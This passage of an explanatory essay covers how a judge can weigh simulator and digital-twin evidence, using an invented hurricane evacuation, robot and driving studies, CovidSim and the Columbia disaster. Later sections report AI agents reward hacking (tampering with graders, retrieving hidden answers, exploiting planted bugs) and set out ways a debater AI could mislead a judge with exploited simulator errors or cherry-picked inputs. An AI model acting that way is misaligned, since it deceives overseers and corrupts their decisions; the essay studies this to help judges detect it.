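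The simulated car failed in 88% of the cases where the real car failed (181 of 206) and in 23% of the cases where the real car succeeded (18 of 79), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A judge who starts with a 20% probability that a plan would fail, and sees one failure from a simulator this good, should raise it only to about 49%. The same simulator's failures came true 91% of the time on the track because most of the settings were hard enough that the real car failed. The 91% figure is correct for those tests but doesn't apply to a fairly safe plan.

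Even the 49% figure depends on the simulator's error rates staying the same in milder settings, which nobody has checked. The researchers also trained a separate version of every network for each car, using images from that car's world. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences in training rather than errors in the simulator.

The false confidence in the table matters at least as much as the false alarms. The real car failed in 25 of the 86 settings that the simulated car had handled, or 29%. When Stocco and colleagues compared how badly the cars had failed, the severity was the same in 165 settings, worse in reality in 76 and worse in simulation in 44. So for distorted images the simulator was, on the whole, too easy. If it had been easier in every setting, its failures would be especially believable, because a plan that fails an easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one.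 But it was easier only on average, and it still failed the car in nearly a quarter of the settings that the real car could handle.

The simulator instead predicted too many failures when the researchers deliberately attacked the networks. In 36 settings, they added a pattern to every camera image that was computed to push the steering left or right. The simulated cars failed in 32 settings. The real cars failed in 22 of those and in none of the other four. For one network, none of the eight simulated failures recurred in the real cars. Stocco and colleagues think that real images are too noisy and variable for such a precise pattern to work reliably, whereas simulated images are clean and predictable. Real-world variation may therefore be most likely to prevent failures that depend on a finely tuned input.

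The experiment also shows that a simulator can match reality on one measure but not another, so checking only one can make it seem more accurate than it is. With undistorted images, the steering angles of the simulated and real cars were statistically indistinguishable, but their positions on the road were not, perhaps because a real car responds to each command with a slight delay and its wheels meet friction.

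Measuring the networks' uncertainty could partly remedy the false confidence. The researchers did this by randomly switching off parts of each network and seeing how much its steering varied. If they had repeated on the real track only the simulated successes with above-median uncertainty, they would have made 42 of the 86 runs and found 21 of the 25 hidden failures. A planner who can run only a few real trials could use a measure like this to choose them.

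### Two robot studies that seem to disagree

Robot-arm researchers often compare average scores instead of individual failures. Two such comparisons seem to contradict each other. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between 0.18 and 0.58 and concludes that simulated performance can't stand in for real performance.

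The two teams measured correlation differently. Yang and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly and 0 if they show no linear trend. Liu and colleagues used Spearman's, which compares rankings instead. It is 1 if simulation and reality put everything in the same order, regardless of the gaps between results.

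The studies also compared different things. Yang and colleagues looked at 22 combinations of a robot and a task, such as sorting objects, stacking them or handling towels. For the 14 new combinations, they trained a control model on real data from the task, then ran it both in simulation and on the real robot. They copied each real arrangement of objects into the simulator. A score was roughly the average share of a task's stages that the robot completed, from 0 to 1. The simulated and real scores differed by 0.04 on average and never by more than 0.11.

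Liu and colleagues compared nine general-purpose robot models on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated part and a real part. They ranked the models by success rate, by how close their failed attempts came to success, and by how far they got with each task, which an AI model estimated from videos. In the published scores, the correlation between simulated and real results was highest for success rate (0.58) and lowest for progress on the task (0.18).

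Careful calibration seems to account for little of the higher figure. Yang and colleagues calibrated the simulated robots in the 14 new combinations, for instance by measuring the friction in a robot's joints. The average error fell from 0.055 to 0.044, but the correlation rose only from 0.95 to 0.97.

The range of the scores matters more. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the true scores, then

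r = s / √(s² + e²)

where r is Pearson's correlation, s is the standard deviation of the true scores (how widely they spread) and e is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. The figures in *Genie Sim Benchmark* imply that e is about 0.05 and s about 0.2. Some tasks were much harder than others, and an error of 0.05 seldom hides such large differences. Now suppose that someone uses the same simulator, with the same errors, to compare several rival models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The correlation falls to about 0.7 although the simulator is no worse. So a correlation of 0.97 across tasks shows that a simulator can tell hard tasks from easy ones. It doesn't show that the simulator can choose between two similar plans for the same task.

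The choice of correlation measure can also make the same simulator look good or bad. For the nine models' progress scores, Spearman's correlation is 0.18, but Pearson's, computed from the same published numbers, is about 0.75. One model, π0.5, scored far above the others in both simulation and reality, and Pearson's correlation gives a lot of weight to such an outlier. Without π0.5, Pearson's correlation drops to about 0.3.

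The low rank correlations also make the simulator look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues ranked the models on the whole of each benchmark, but the simulated and real parts share only six tasks. A model that does well at one set of tasks and badly at another would rank differently in the two parts even if the simulator were perfect. Real success rates were also low, ranging from 0% to 17%, with eight of the nine models below 5%. The percentages are consistent with about 170 attempts per model, in which case only about five successes separated second place from joint sixth. InternVLA-A1 came second in reality and tied for seventh in simulation, but chance in either part could account for much of that difference.

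The six shared tasks allow a fairer comparison, and the gap between simulation and reality varied among them. Most models did much worse in reality at hanging up mugs and inserting tubes, which require precise alignment or complicated contact. On average, they did slightly better in reality at filling a pen holder, which tolerates small errors. As with the drone's geofence, the simulation's errors were concentrated in the situations that are hardest to model.

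### Matching scores without matching failures

Even a perfect correlation between average scores would not show that any particular simulated failure is real. Take three robot tasks, each with ten arrangements of objects, and suppose that these are the results:

| Task | Arrangements that fail in simulation | Arrangements that fail in reality | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
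| Sort blocks | 1 to 3 | 8 to 10 | 0.7 |
| Hang mugs | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 0.5 |

The simulated and real scores are identical, so the correlation is 1 and the average error is zero. But none of the nine simulated failures happened in reality, and the simulator predicted none of the nine real ones. If a critic showed the judge a simulation of the robot dropping a mug in arrangement 2, the matching scores would not be evidence that the real robot would drop it.

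The example is extreme, since three or four of the nine simulated failures would match real ones by luck if they fell on arrangements at random. That is a reason for caution about small studies in which a few simulated failures do recur in reality, because some matches are expected by luck whenever real failures are common, as they were on the toy car's track.

*Genie Sim* describes a simulated failure that came from the simulator's settings. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues recorded a real robot's commands as it handled several objects, and replayed them in simulation. They fitted the objects' properties in one physics program and transferred them to another. In the second program, the robot failed to lift a sponge, and a shuttlecock and a pen rolled away before its fingers closed. After the researchers adjusted how that program handled contact and damping, the robot completed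 all three tasks with the same commands. Before that adjustment, a critic could have shown the judge a convincing video of the robot failing.

Average scores are the right evidence for some claims. If a critic says that a robot will drop about half the mugs, a simulator that has predicted such rates to within a few percentage points is good evidence, even if it can't predict which mugs the robot will drop. Simulation is also good evidence that a plan would probably fail, if the claim rests on a fair sample of runs and the simulator has predicted failure rates well for similar plans.

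The critic of the invented evacuation might claim that it has a 60% chance of running late, or that it will fail because traffic will jam at one particular junction around hour nine. If the traffic program has correctly predicted, over many past storms, what share of evacuations would run late, that record supports the 60% claim. It gives much less support to the claim about the junction. To assess that claim, the judge would want to know how many of the jams that the program predicted in past storms formed, and how often it predicted jams at junctions that stayed clear.

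## What should a judge check before trusting a simulator or a digital twin?

A judge hardly needs to know how a traffic program works if they can look up how accurately it forecast dozens of past evacuations. Few simulators have such a record, and none has one for the plan in dispute, because nobody has tried it. So the debaters usually have to argue from how the modellers built the program and how well it performs on easier problems. Scientists and philosophers disagree about how much this evidence can establish.

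### Can anyone show that a model is right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because such systems are open, meaning that something outside the model can always affect the result. In their example, a writer says she will stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but did not account for that possibility. A groundwater model also leaves out things that could affect its result, and its makers know the rock only from scattered measurements.

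A model can match observations and still be wrong. Suppose a traffic program assumes two people per car when there are really 2.5, and 6,250 cars an hour when only 5,000 get through. The errors cancel, and the program correctly shows 12,500 people an hour leaving. If families then travel three to a car and the modellers enter that number, the program will show 18,750 people an hour instead of the true 15,000. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five models that researchers had later compared with what happened. None had predicted it accurately. In such cases, the modellers had typically misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate how conditions would change.

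Oreskes and colleagues would therefore replace the word "validated" with "confirmed", since confirmation comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. They want the modeller to show how closely the model matches the world and where it stops matching. A judge who agrees will give a debater no credit for calling a model "validated", and will ask how large its errors were and under what conditions. Oreskes and colleagues also think that models are most useful for challenging existing beliefs, which is roughly how a critic of a plan uses one, but the critic's results need as much support as results that favor the plan.

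Other philosophers reply that a model should be judged by its fitness for a purpose rather than its truth, since modellers know from the start that their simplifications are false. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2024) lists fitness for purpose among several ways to think about a model's quality, alongside accurate representation. On the adequacy-for-purpose view, a model is adequate if particular users, using it in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve their purpose. A model that reliably predicts whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level in the next 48 hours could be useless to a planner who wants to know which streets will flood in 2080. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other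 variables.

This view helps a judge because critics use simulators to support claims of different strengths. A crude program may be adequate to show that an evacuation could fail, but not that it probably would. A program may also compare plans well without reliably predicting whether any of them will meet a deadline. If it understates the capacity of every road by 20%, it may still rank contraflow above ordinary lanes, because the error affects both, but it may wrongly show both missing the 24-hour limit. North Carolina's engineers used their traffic models mainly for comparisons. A critic who used such a model to argue about a deadline would have to justify the new use.

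The adequacy-for-purpose view leaves open who chooses the purpose. Oreskes and colleagues raise this problem with Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, where one group of modellers aimed only for a model "adequate" for showing compliance with federal rules. That standard assumes that the rules are adequate. In a debate, the judge should set the purpose, or a debater will choose one that suits the simulator. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) describes a practical difficulty from research on microbes. When one group produces the data and another uses them, adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate the data. A judge may face the same difficulty with a simulator that neither debater built.

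### The program and its inputs

The debaters need to agree on what the simulation is testing before they argue about its code. In *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024) divide a simulated test into a subject, its environment, a task and a rule for deciding whether the subject did what it should. In the invented evacuation, the subject is the lane-reversal plan, and the environment is the roads, the weather and the residents. The task is to move 300,000 people, and the rule is that nobody remains on the road at hour 24. If the debaters' real disagreement is over whether 200 stragglers count as failure, improving the traffic program won't resolve it.

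Verification, the check on whether the program correctly computes its model, usually starts with problems simple enough to solve exactly. For example, 1,000 cars queuing for a road that carries 500 an hour should take two hours to clear. Oreskes and colleagues call this bench-marking, and point out that a match doesn't show how the program handles the problems it is needed for, which are too complicated to solve by hand. A mismatch is still serious, and easy for a judge to understand. A test with ten simulated cars that all leave at the first exit would expose the bug described earlier, because the program would still count ten cars on the motorway.

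An outsider can also rerun the program. CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates an epidemic person by person, and its results in March 2020 helped move the UK government from a policy of herd immunity towards suppressing the virus. Outside researchers later reproduced the published figures exactly with the original program, but only in one cloud-computing environment and not on a Linux machine. A judge would want to know how far apart the two sets of results were, because a mismatch alone doesn't make the published figures wrong.

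The judge should then ask whether each important input was measured, borrowed from another place, guessed, or adjusted until the output looked right. Even the settings in a physical test can be inaccurate. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses facilities that spray artificial rain to test the sensors of self-driving cars. At one of them, a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31 on average. A critic who reported that a car's sensors failed in 50 millimetres of rain an hour would be overstating the rain and therefore understating the sensors' weakness. In another experiment, a laser sensor's view of its target got worse as the rain setting rose, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The experimenters thought this was because different nozzles had changed the size and spread of the drops, which the settings alone would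 not show.

### Tests that the simulator could have failed

A simulator nearly always fits the data its makers used to adjust it, so a judge should look for a test on other data. Modellers often split their observations in two, fit the model to one half and test it on the other. Oreskes and colleagues found that the model usually does badly on the second half, and that the modellers then commonly adjust it again and describe the result as verified. By then they have used all the data for fitting. Even a poor model can pass by luck if the modellers try enough versions, so a judge should ask how many versions they tested on the second half, as well as whether the final one passed.

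Even an honest test of this kind may be too easy. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed testing models of river flow in conditions as close as possible to those of their intended use. If a model only has to describe the same river in similar years, the modeller can fit it to one period and test it on another. A model meant for a river without measurements should pass a test on a neighbouring river whose data were not used to fit it. A model meant for a changed climate should be fitted to wet years and tested on dry ones, or the reverse. If both the river and the climate will be new, the test should change both.

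The evacuation calls for the hardest of these tests, because the modellers have fitted the traffic program to ordinary days in one city and nobody has seen that city evacuate. The closest they can come is to fit a program to ordinary days in another city and check how well it predicts an evacuation that took place there. More than 20 years after Klemeš wrote, hydrologists still rarely used anything but his easiest test, so a judge shouldn't assume that a simulator has passed a harder one. Klemeš also warned that a model must pass the tests to be adequate, but that passing them all doesn't prove it is.

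The direction of any error matters as well as its size. If the program underestimates queues on holiday weekends and would also underestimate them in an evacuation, a simulated failure is more convincing.

Simulations of people are especially hard to test. In *Reasoning Beyond Predictive Validity* (2015), Hofmann, who writes from experience with military simulations, notes that people can learn of a prediction and deliberately act against it. He also warns that accurate details, such as vehicle speeds, don't guarantee an accurate overall result. He still thinks such simulations can support a decision, for instance when a plan fails even with every assumption in its favor.

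The critic's test with full cars, prompt departures and no crashes is an argument of this kind, but its result depends on the program as well as the inputs. If the program can't represent people who leave before the order, even the most generous inputs leave out something that would help the plan.

### Which inputs decide the result?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a simulator's output changes when its inputs change. CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which have no bearing on COVID-19. With advice from the program's developers, the outside researchers varied 60 of them and kept the 19 that affected the output most. They gave each a plausible range and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression plans. Both plans combined social distancing, closing schools and universities, isolating suspected cases and quarantining households, but one brought in its strictest measures sooner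 and was simulated with a slightly less infectious virus.

Imperial had published a figure of 8,700 deaths for the stricter plan. The researchers' average was almost double that, with a small chance of five or six times as many. The standard deviation of the inputs was on average about 20% of their mean, while that of the output was about 61%, so the program roughly tripled the relative uncertainty for the stricter plan. It doubled the uncertainty for the looser one. A single run doesn't show this uncertainty. Deaths under the looser plan reached 50,000 after about 600 days with the standard inputs, but in under 200 days with other plausible inputs.

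The analysis also showed which inputs mattered most. Three alone accounted for about half the variation in deaths under the stricter plan and two thirds under the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before isolating cases. A judge with 940 disputed numbers and little time could reasonably concentrate on those three.

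Sensitivity analysis covers only what is in the program, and only the ranges that somebody chose. Even with 19 inputs varying, the predictions for both plans poorly matched the number of deaths in the UK. One reason is that the real epidemic seems to have started earlier than the program assumed. Imperial's team hadn't claimed that its settings would match the coming months. Its main conclusions were that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Starting the epidemic too late makes the program count too few early deaths, which doesn't weaken the case against doing nothing.

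Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations that matter. In the critic's simulation of the evacuation, 120,000 cars get out in 24 hours. The table shows how many people remain on the road, depending on how many ride in each car and what share of residents leave before the order.

| People per car | Nobody leaves early | 10% leave early | 20% leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
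| 2.25 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan still fails if the critic either raises the number of people per car to 2.25 or has 10% of residents leave early, but it works if the critic makes both changes. A critic who tested each change separately could truthfully report that the plan failed both times. The judge should ask for a run that changes every doubtful input together, each within its plausible range.

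### An official procedure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has to decide whether to trust simulations, which makers of medical devices submit as evidence. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a procedure for simulations built on physics or other scientific principles. Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022) reported that the draft of the FDA document set out nine steps and relied heavily on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The table applies the steps to the invented evacuation.

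| Step | In the invented evacuation |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Will everyone be off the road by hour 24? |
| 2. Define the context of use: what the simulator will contribute to the answer | The traffic program estimates how many people will still be on the road |
| 3. Assess the risk of relying on it | High, if the critic has no other evidence |
| 4. Identify the evidence that it is credible | Benchmarks, traffic counts, an evacuation elsewhere |
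| 5. Set goals for that evidence | Predict the flow of cars in the other evacuation to within 5% |
| 6. Ask whether meeting the goals would be enough | Yes: an error of 5% can't explain a shortfall of 60,000 people |
| 7. Gather the evidence | Run the tests |
| 8. See whether it meets the goals, and reassess | The typical error is 15%, so the shortfall is less certain |
| 9. Write a report | Include the tests that the program failed |

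The risk in step 3 depends on model influence and decision consequence. *Context of Use Table*, a one-page guide for drug modellers, defines model influence as the model's contribution to the decision relative to other evidence, and prompts modellers to consider how the decision might change without the model. A simulator's influence is high if it is the critic's only evidence, but low if the police have already watched a smaller evacuation jam at the same junction. Decision consequence is the severity of the harm if the decision is wrong. The greater the influence and the consequence, the more evidence a judge needs before trusting the simulator.

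A manufacturer normally submits a simulation to show that its device works, so the obvious danger is false confidence in the device. When a critic submits a simulation to show that a city's hurricane evacuation plan would fail, wrongly accepting it may leave the city without a plan that would have worked. But if the judge wrongly rejects the simulation, people may be stuck in their cars when the storm arrives. The judge needs to weigh both harms before deciding how much evidence to demand.

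Setting the accuracy goals before testing the simulator is useful in a debate. If the planner and critic agree beforehand that an error of 5% is acceptable, the critic can't raise the limit to 15% after seeing the results, and the planner can't lower it to 1%.

The device guidance doesn't cover simulators that learned their behavior purely from data. The nearest equivalent for those is the FDA's draft guidance on drug regulation, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It has seven steps and, according to DiMe's summary, also bases risk on how much the model influences the decision and on the decision's consequences.

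NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, likewise covers how much a decision depends on a model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In the 2008 version, a simulation gets a score from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. Five concern the simulation and its results: verification, validation, the source of the inputs, the uncertainty of the results and their robustness when inputs change. The other three are the model's history of use, the management of the project and the qualifications of the people involved. A judge shouldn't average the scores, because high scores for a bug-free program and well-qualified people would then offset a low score for guessed inputs.

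Rules for automated vehicles put more weight on comparison with the real machine. UN guidance combines simulation with tests on tracks and public roads, as Xia and colleagues note. Its criteria for a simulation are what it can do, how accurate and correct it is, what skill its users need and whether it suits the purpose. A 2022 EU regulation on automated driving requires a similar assessment of credibility. A judge can apply the same criteria to a simulation of an evacuation, but can't compare it with track tests, as engineers can with a vehicle before it is sold.

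### Why engineers discounted a warning about Columbia

NASA wrote its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, a formula fitted to tests in which small projectiles struck the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath on re-entry. Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* (2003) reported that the team discounted this prediction. Columbia broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

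The engineers had reasons for their decision. Crater had usually predicted deeper holes than the test projectiles made, and it ignored a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. The foam was also far outside the range of the tests. One of the team's own slides listed its volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the test projectiles.

Crater's record of exaggeration came from small projectiles. If the foam was too large for Crater's prediction to mean much, it was also too large for anyone to assume that Crater was exaggerating as usual, so the record and the foam's size can't be combined as reasons for reassurance. A warning from a simulator outside its tested range may be nearly worthless, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. In that case the judge should return to the probability of failure they had before the run, which may be uncomfortably high, and has no grounds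 for going below it.

The engineers could have reduced their uncertainty by looking at the wing. In its report, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The board also described heavy pressure to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Some employees worried that the deadline would affect safety decisions. Such pressure could make it easier to accept reasons for ignoring a warning.

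But Crater had predicted damage to the tiles, whereas the fatal damage was to the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. The board found that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for evaluating this kind of damage, according to its findings, also reprinted by Spaceflight Now. It turned to physical tests for better evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003) explains that an outside institute modelled the impact to help set up these tests. A block of foam fired at a real panel then made a hole about 16 inches across. A critic who relied on Crater would have been right that the shuttle was in danger but wrong about where the damage was. An inspection of the tiles alone might have found nothing alarming and reassured everyone.

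### What live data adds

Crater received no measurements from Columbia's wing during the flight. Live data can improve a digital twin's predictions by letting it start from the system's actual condition, such as the number of cars on each road at 5 p.m. Operators can also use the data to correct outdated settings, such as the capacity of a road that has since been resurfaced.

Live data also lets a judge check a twin's past forecasts. If the twin stores each forecast before the outcome is known, nobody can have fitted the forecast to that outcome. A year of hourly traffic forecasts contains 8,760 such tests, although they aren't all independent, because a single week of roadworks may affect many of them. The judge can calculate a false alarm rate for ordinary traffic from how often the twin predicted jams that never formed. The National Academies committee that described the two-way flow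 of data also wants testing to continue while a twin is in use. Each update changes the program, so last year's results may no longer apply.

In 2013, San Diego began using a system of this kind on about 20 miles of Interstate 15. It took in live traffic data, simulated conditions up to about an hour ahead and compared possible responses, such as changing the traffic signals. If a crash closed two lanes on a weekday, a judge would have good reason to prefer the system's forecast to one from a program fitted once to old data, because the system had processed data from many crashes and was forecasting only the next hour.

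Even years of live traffic data would contain nothing about an evacuation that sends outbound cars down inbound lanes. A long record of accurate weekday forecasts could therefore make a judge overconfident in a digital twin's forecast of that evacuation.

Another problem is that people adapt to the plan. If residents hear that the motorway will jam at hour nine, some will leave at hour two and others will stay at home. The twin can pick up these choices once the traffic changes, but the judge has to decide months earlier. The operators' actions also distort the twin's record. If it predicts a jam and they prevent it by changing the signals, the forecast looks like a false alarm. A judge who wants the false alarm rate should therefore count only the forecasts that nobody acted on.

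The twin may be more useful once the evacuation has begun. At a steady rate, the city needs to get about 75,000 people out in the first six hours to finish on time. If live counts show that only 60,000 have left by then, officials could open another route or direct people to shelters. A planner who adds such a checkpoint only needs to persuade the judge that the city would notice a failure in time to respond, not that the original forecast was right.

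### Checking the invented evacuation

Suppose the critic's traffic program has gone through these checks. Its forecasts for an evacuation in another city were too high about as often as they were too low, and the errors had a standard deviation of 15%. The judge assumes that its errors here will follow a bell curve of the same width, and has no other evidence about the plan. Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it.

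| Correction | People who get out by road in 24 hours | People still on the road | Chance that the plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 60,000 | 95% |
| Stop counting 3,000 cars that had turned off | 246,000 | 54,000 | 93% |
| Use 2.3 people per car, as counted before a smaller storm | 282,900 | 17,100 | 66% |
| Allow for 5% of residents leaving before the order | 282,900 | 2,100 | 52% |
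| Allow for trailers that reduce the flow of cars by 5% | 268,800 | 16,200 | 66% |

The program did have a bug, but fixing it barely changes the result, so proving that the bug existed would not have rescued the plan. The result depends far more on the number of people per car, which the police could estimate better by counting at the roadside.

The corrections for early departures and trailers almost exactly cancel. A planner would be happy to stop at 52%, and a critic would prefer to mention the trailers but not the early departures. The judge should ask each debater for the most important correction that would hurt their own case.

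The 15% error now matters more than any of the remaining corrections. With the last row's figures, the plan would work if the real roads carried about 6% more cars than the program predicts, and errors of that size would be common. If the program's errors had a standard deviation of only 3%, the plan would have a 98% chance of failing with the same shortfall. So the critic would gain more from testing the program on other evacuations than from running this one again.

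## How can a debater use a simulator's errors to win?

Testing a traffic program on other evacuations shows how large its errors usually are when somebody chooses the settings in good faith. A critic that wants to win may instead try thousands of settings and show the judge the one that strands the most people. The program is likely to be badly wrong at that setting. The critic can find the error without knowing about it, just by looking for the worst result.

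### Why a search for bad results finds errors

Suppose the real roads would carry 14,000 people an hour at every plausible setting. The invented evacuation needs 12,500, so the plan would work. Suppose also that the program's error varies from one setting to the next, following a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 people an hour. The plan then fails in about 7% of single runs at random settings. On average, the lowest result is about 12,500 people an hour in a set of 10 runs, 11,500 in a set of 100 and 10,800 in a set of 1,000. The results get lower only because a longer search finds larger errors, since the roads' real capacity is the same at every setting.

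In practice some settings really are worse than others, so an extreme result is usually part truth and part error. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the error's average share of the gap between an extreme result and the average one is

e² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the real differences between settings and e is that of the program's errors. If the two are equal, error accounts for half of the gap. If the errors are spread twice as widely as the real differences, it accounts for 80%.

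Bugs can be worse than this because their errors don't follow a bell curve. A program may be accurate at nearly every setting and give an absurd result at one in a million. Random runs would almost never reach that setting, but a search that keeps adjusting the inputs to make the result worse may lead directly to it.

### Searches that broke their simulators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples from digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps those that score best. In one from 1997, a researcher used it to look for a way to brake aircraft landing on a carrier without straining the plane or the pilot. Almost at once it produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The researcher found no fault in the search and began to suspect the simulated physics. Some solutions braked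 so violently that the force was too large a number for the program to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored some of the most destructive landings as the gentlest.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added examples from newer AI systems. The table's first two rows come from the older collection and the other three from the newer one.

| Task | The simulator's error | What looked wrong |
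|---|---|---|
| Evolve creatures that swim | Small calculation errors built up when body parts twitched quickly, and pushed the creature along | It swam unrealistically fast |
| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Nothing kept atoms from occupying the same point | All the atoms were in one place |
| Win at hide-and-seek | Players could push themselves along while off the ground | Seekers rode on top of boxes to the hiders' shelter |
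| Survive in an AI model's imitation of the game *Doom* | Certain movements stopped the monsters from shooting | Fireballs began to form and then vanished |
| Win small battles in *StarCraft II* | Units that left the permitted area came under the control of the game's own AI | Scores rose, but the researchers watched the play and saw the units running away |

Repairing one error can leave others for a search to exploit. After the physicists changed the carbon model to keep atoms apart, the search found arrangements that broke another law of physics, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), an AI model searched for the arrangement of solar panels that collects the most energy in a day. Its first designs seemed about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some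 of the panels floated in mid-air. Once the scoring penalised unsupported panels, the search produced slivers less than a millimetre across, which let simulated light pass through solid material. A coding agent and a human expert caught these faults by inspecting the designs. After the repairs, the best design beat an earlier human one with the same panel area by 2.9%.

In these cases people noticed the errors because the success was too good or looked ridiculous. A judge can't count on such signs when a critic exploits an error to make a plan fail. A simulated traffic jam caused by a bug looks like any other traffic jam, so it doesn't stand out the way a floating solar panel does.

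Programs that search for failures do something closer to what a critic does. *DriveFuzz* (2022) altered simulated road scenes until self-driving software drove badly, which exposed 34 bugs. Three were in the simulator, CARLA, and the rest were in the driving software, so most were worth knowing about. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favorable result with cruder simulators. It ran the same scenarios in a crude simulator and a detailed one. Of the failures in the crude simulator, only 6.5% recurred in the detailed one for one driving system and 9.3% for another. Six searches using only the crude simulator, 3,675 tests in all, looked for failures involving a car cutting in and found none that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches of the same length in the detailed simulator found about 129 each. The detailed simulator isn't reality either, but a critic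 using the crude one would clearly have found mostly the simulator's own errors.

### How often do AI agents exploit errors?

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft. A check of all 2,912 attempts found cheating in 38 (1.3%). Some agents tried to alter the grading program, while others searched for hidden answers or returned stored ones. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the real grader ran where the agents couldn't reach it.

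Agents cheat far more often when an exploit is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted bugs in the source code of text games and let the agents read it. On average, the 12 models exploited a bug in 34.8% of their three-game series. A critic with its own copy of a simulator may resemble these agents more than those in *OWE-Bench*, because it can run and inspect the program it is trying to exploit.

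Dharna and colleagues suggest that the more capable a searcher is, the less its designers can rely on the usual constraints. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers some support. Of two closely related models, the one with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) exploited its environment substantially more. But a capable agent that can find an error won't necessarily use it. In *OWE-Bench*, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of cheating, 5.3%, but came eighth of the 14 models.

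All these agents were seeking high scores. None was trying to persuade a judge that somebody else's plan would fail, so applying the results to debaters is an inference. The inference is reasonable if developers train debaters by rewarding them for winning, because debaters will then be rewarded for false alarms the judge can't spot. But a debater's opponent may expose the simulator's error, which could make exploiting it less attractive.

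### Four ways to mislead with a simulated failure

In the invented evacuation, the program has a bug that keeps counting cars after they turn off the motorway. The critic can magnify the error by assuming that many more families have relatives inland. If 20,000 cars turn off, the program counts 40,000 people as stuck who are safe with relatives. In reality those families would ease the traffic, so an assumption that should help the plan makes it look worse.

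The critic can win without a bug by choosing extreme inputs. It might assume few people per car, late departures, many trailers, heavy rain and a crash at the busiest junction. Each could have a one-in-ten chance of happening, which a judge would accept as plausible. If the five were independent, they would all happen together once in 100,000 evacuations. Heavy rain causes crashes, so the true chance is higher, and the critic should have to estimate it.

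Extreme inputs can also crash a program. Lehman and colleagues describe a student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program, produced by digital evolution, won many games by starting with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed.

A critic can leave out something that would rescue the plan and still truthfully say that the simulated accident is realistic. Suppose the motorway has four outbound lanes, each carrying 1,250 cars an hour with two people in each car, and a wreck closes one lane at hour six. If the program has no police or tow trucks, the lane stays shut until hour 24 and 45,000 fewer people get out. If the police clear the wreck within an hour, only 2,500 fewer do. The program may also make every driver queue behind the wreck while a parallel road stands empty.

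The critic may also want to define failure after seeing the results. If the last car gets out at hour 25 and the storm arrives at hour 36, the plan has missed its 24-hour goal but nobody is in danger. If everyone is out by hour 23, the critic can still complain that some families queued for nine hours. Rules in published tests can be just as debatable. In one of Sorokin and colleagues' tests, a car fails if it comes within half a metre of another vehicle or misses its goal area by more than two metres, so stopping safely three metres short counts the same as nearly hitting another vehicle.

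### The planner can do the same

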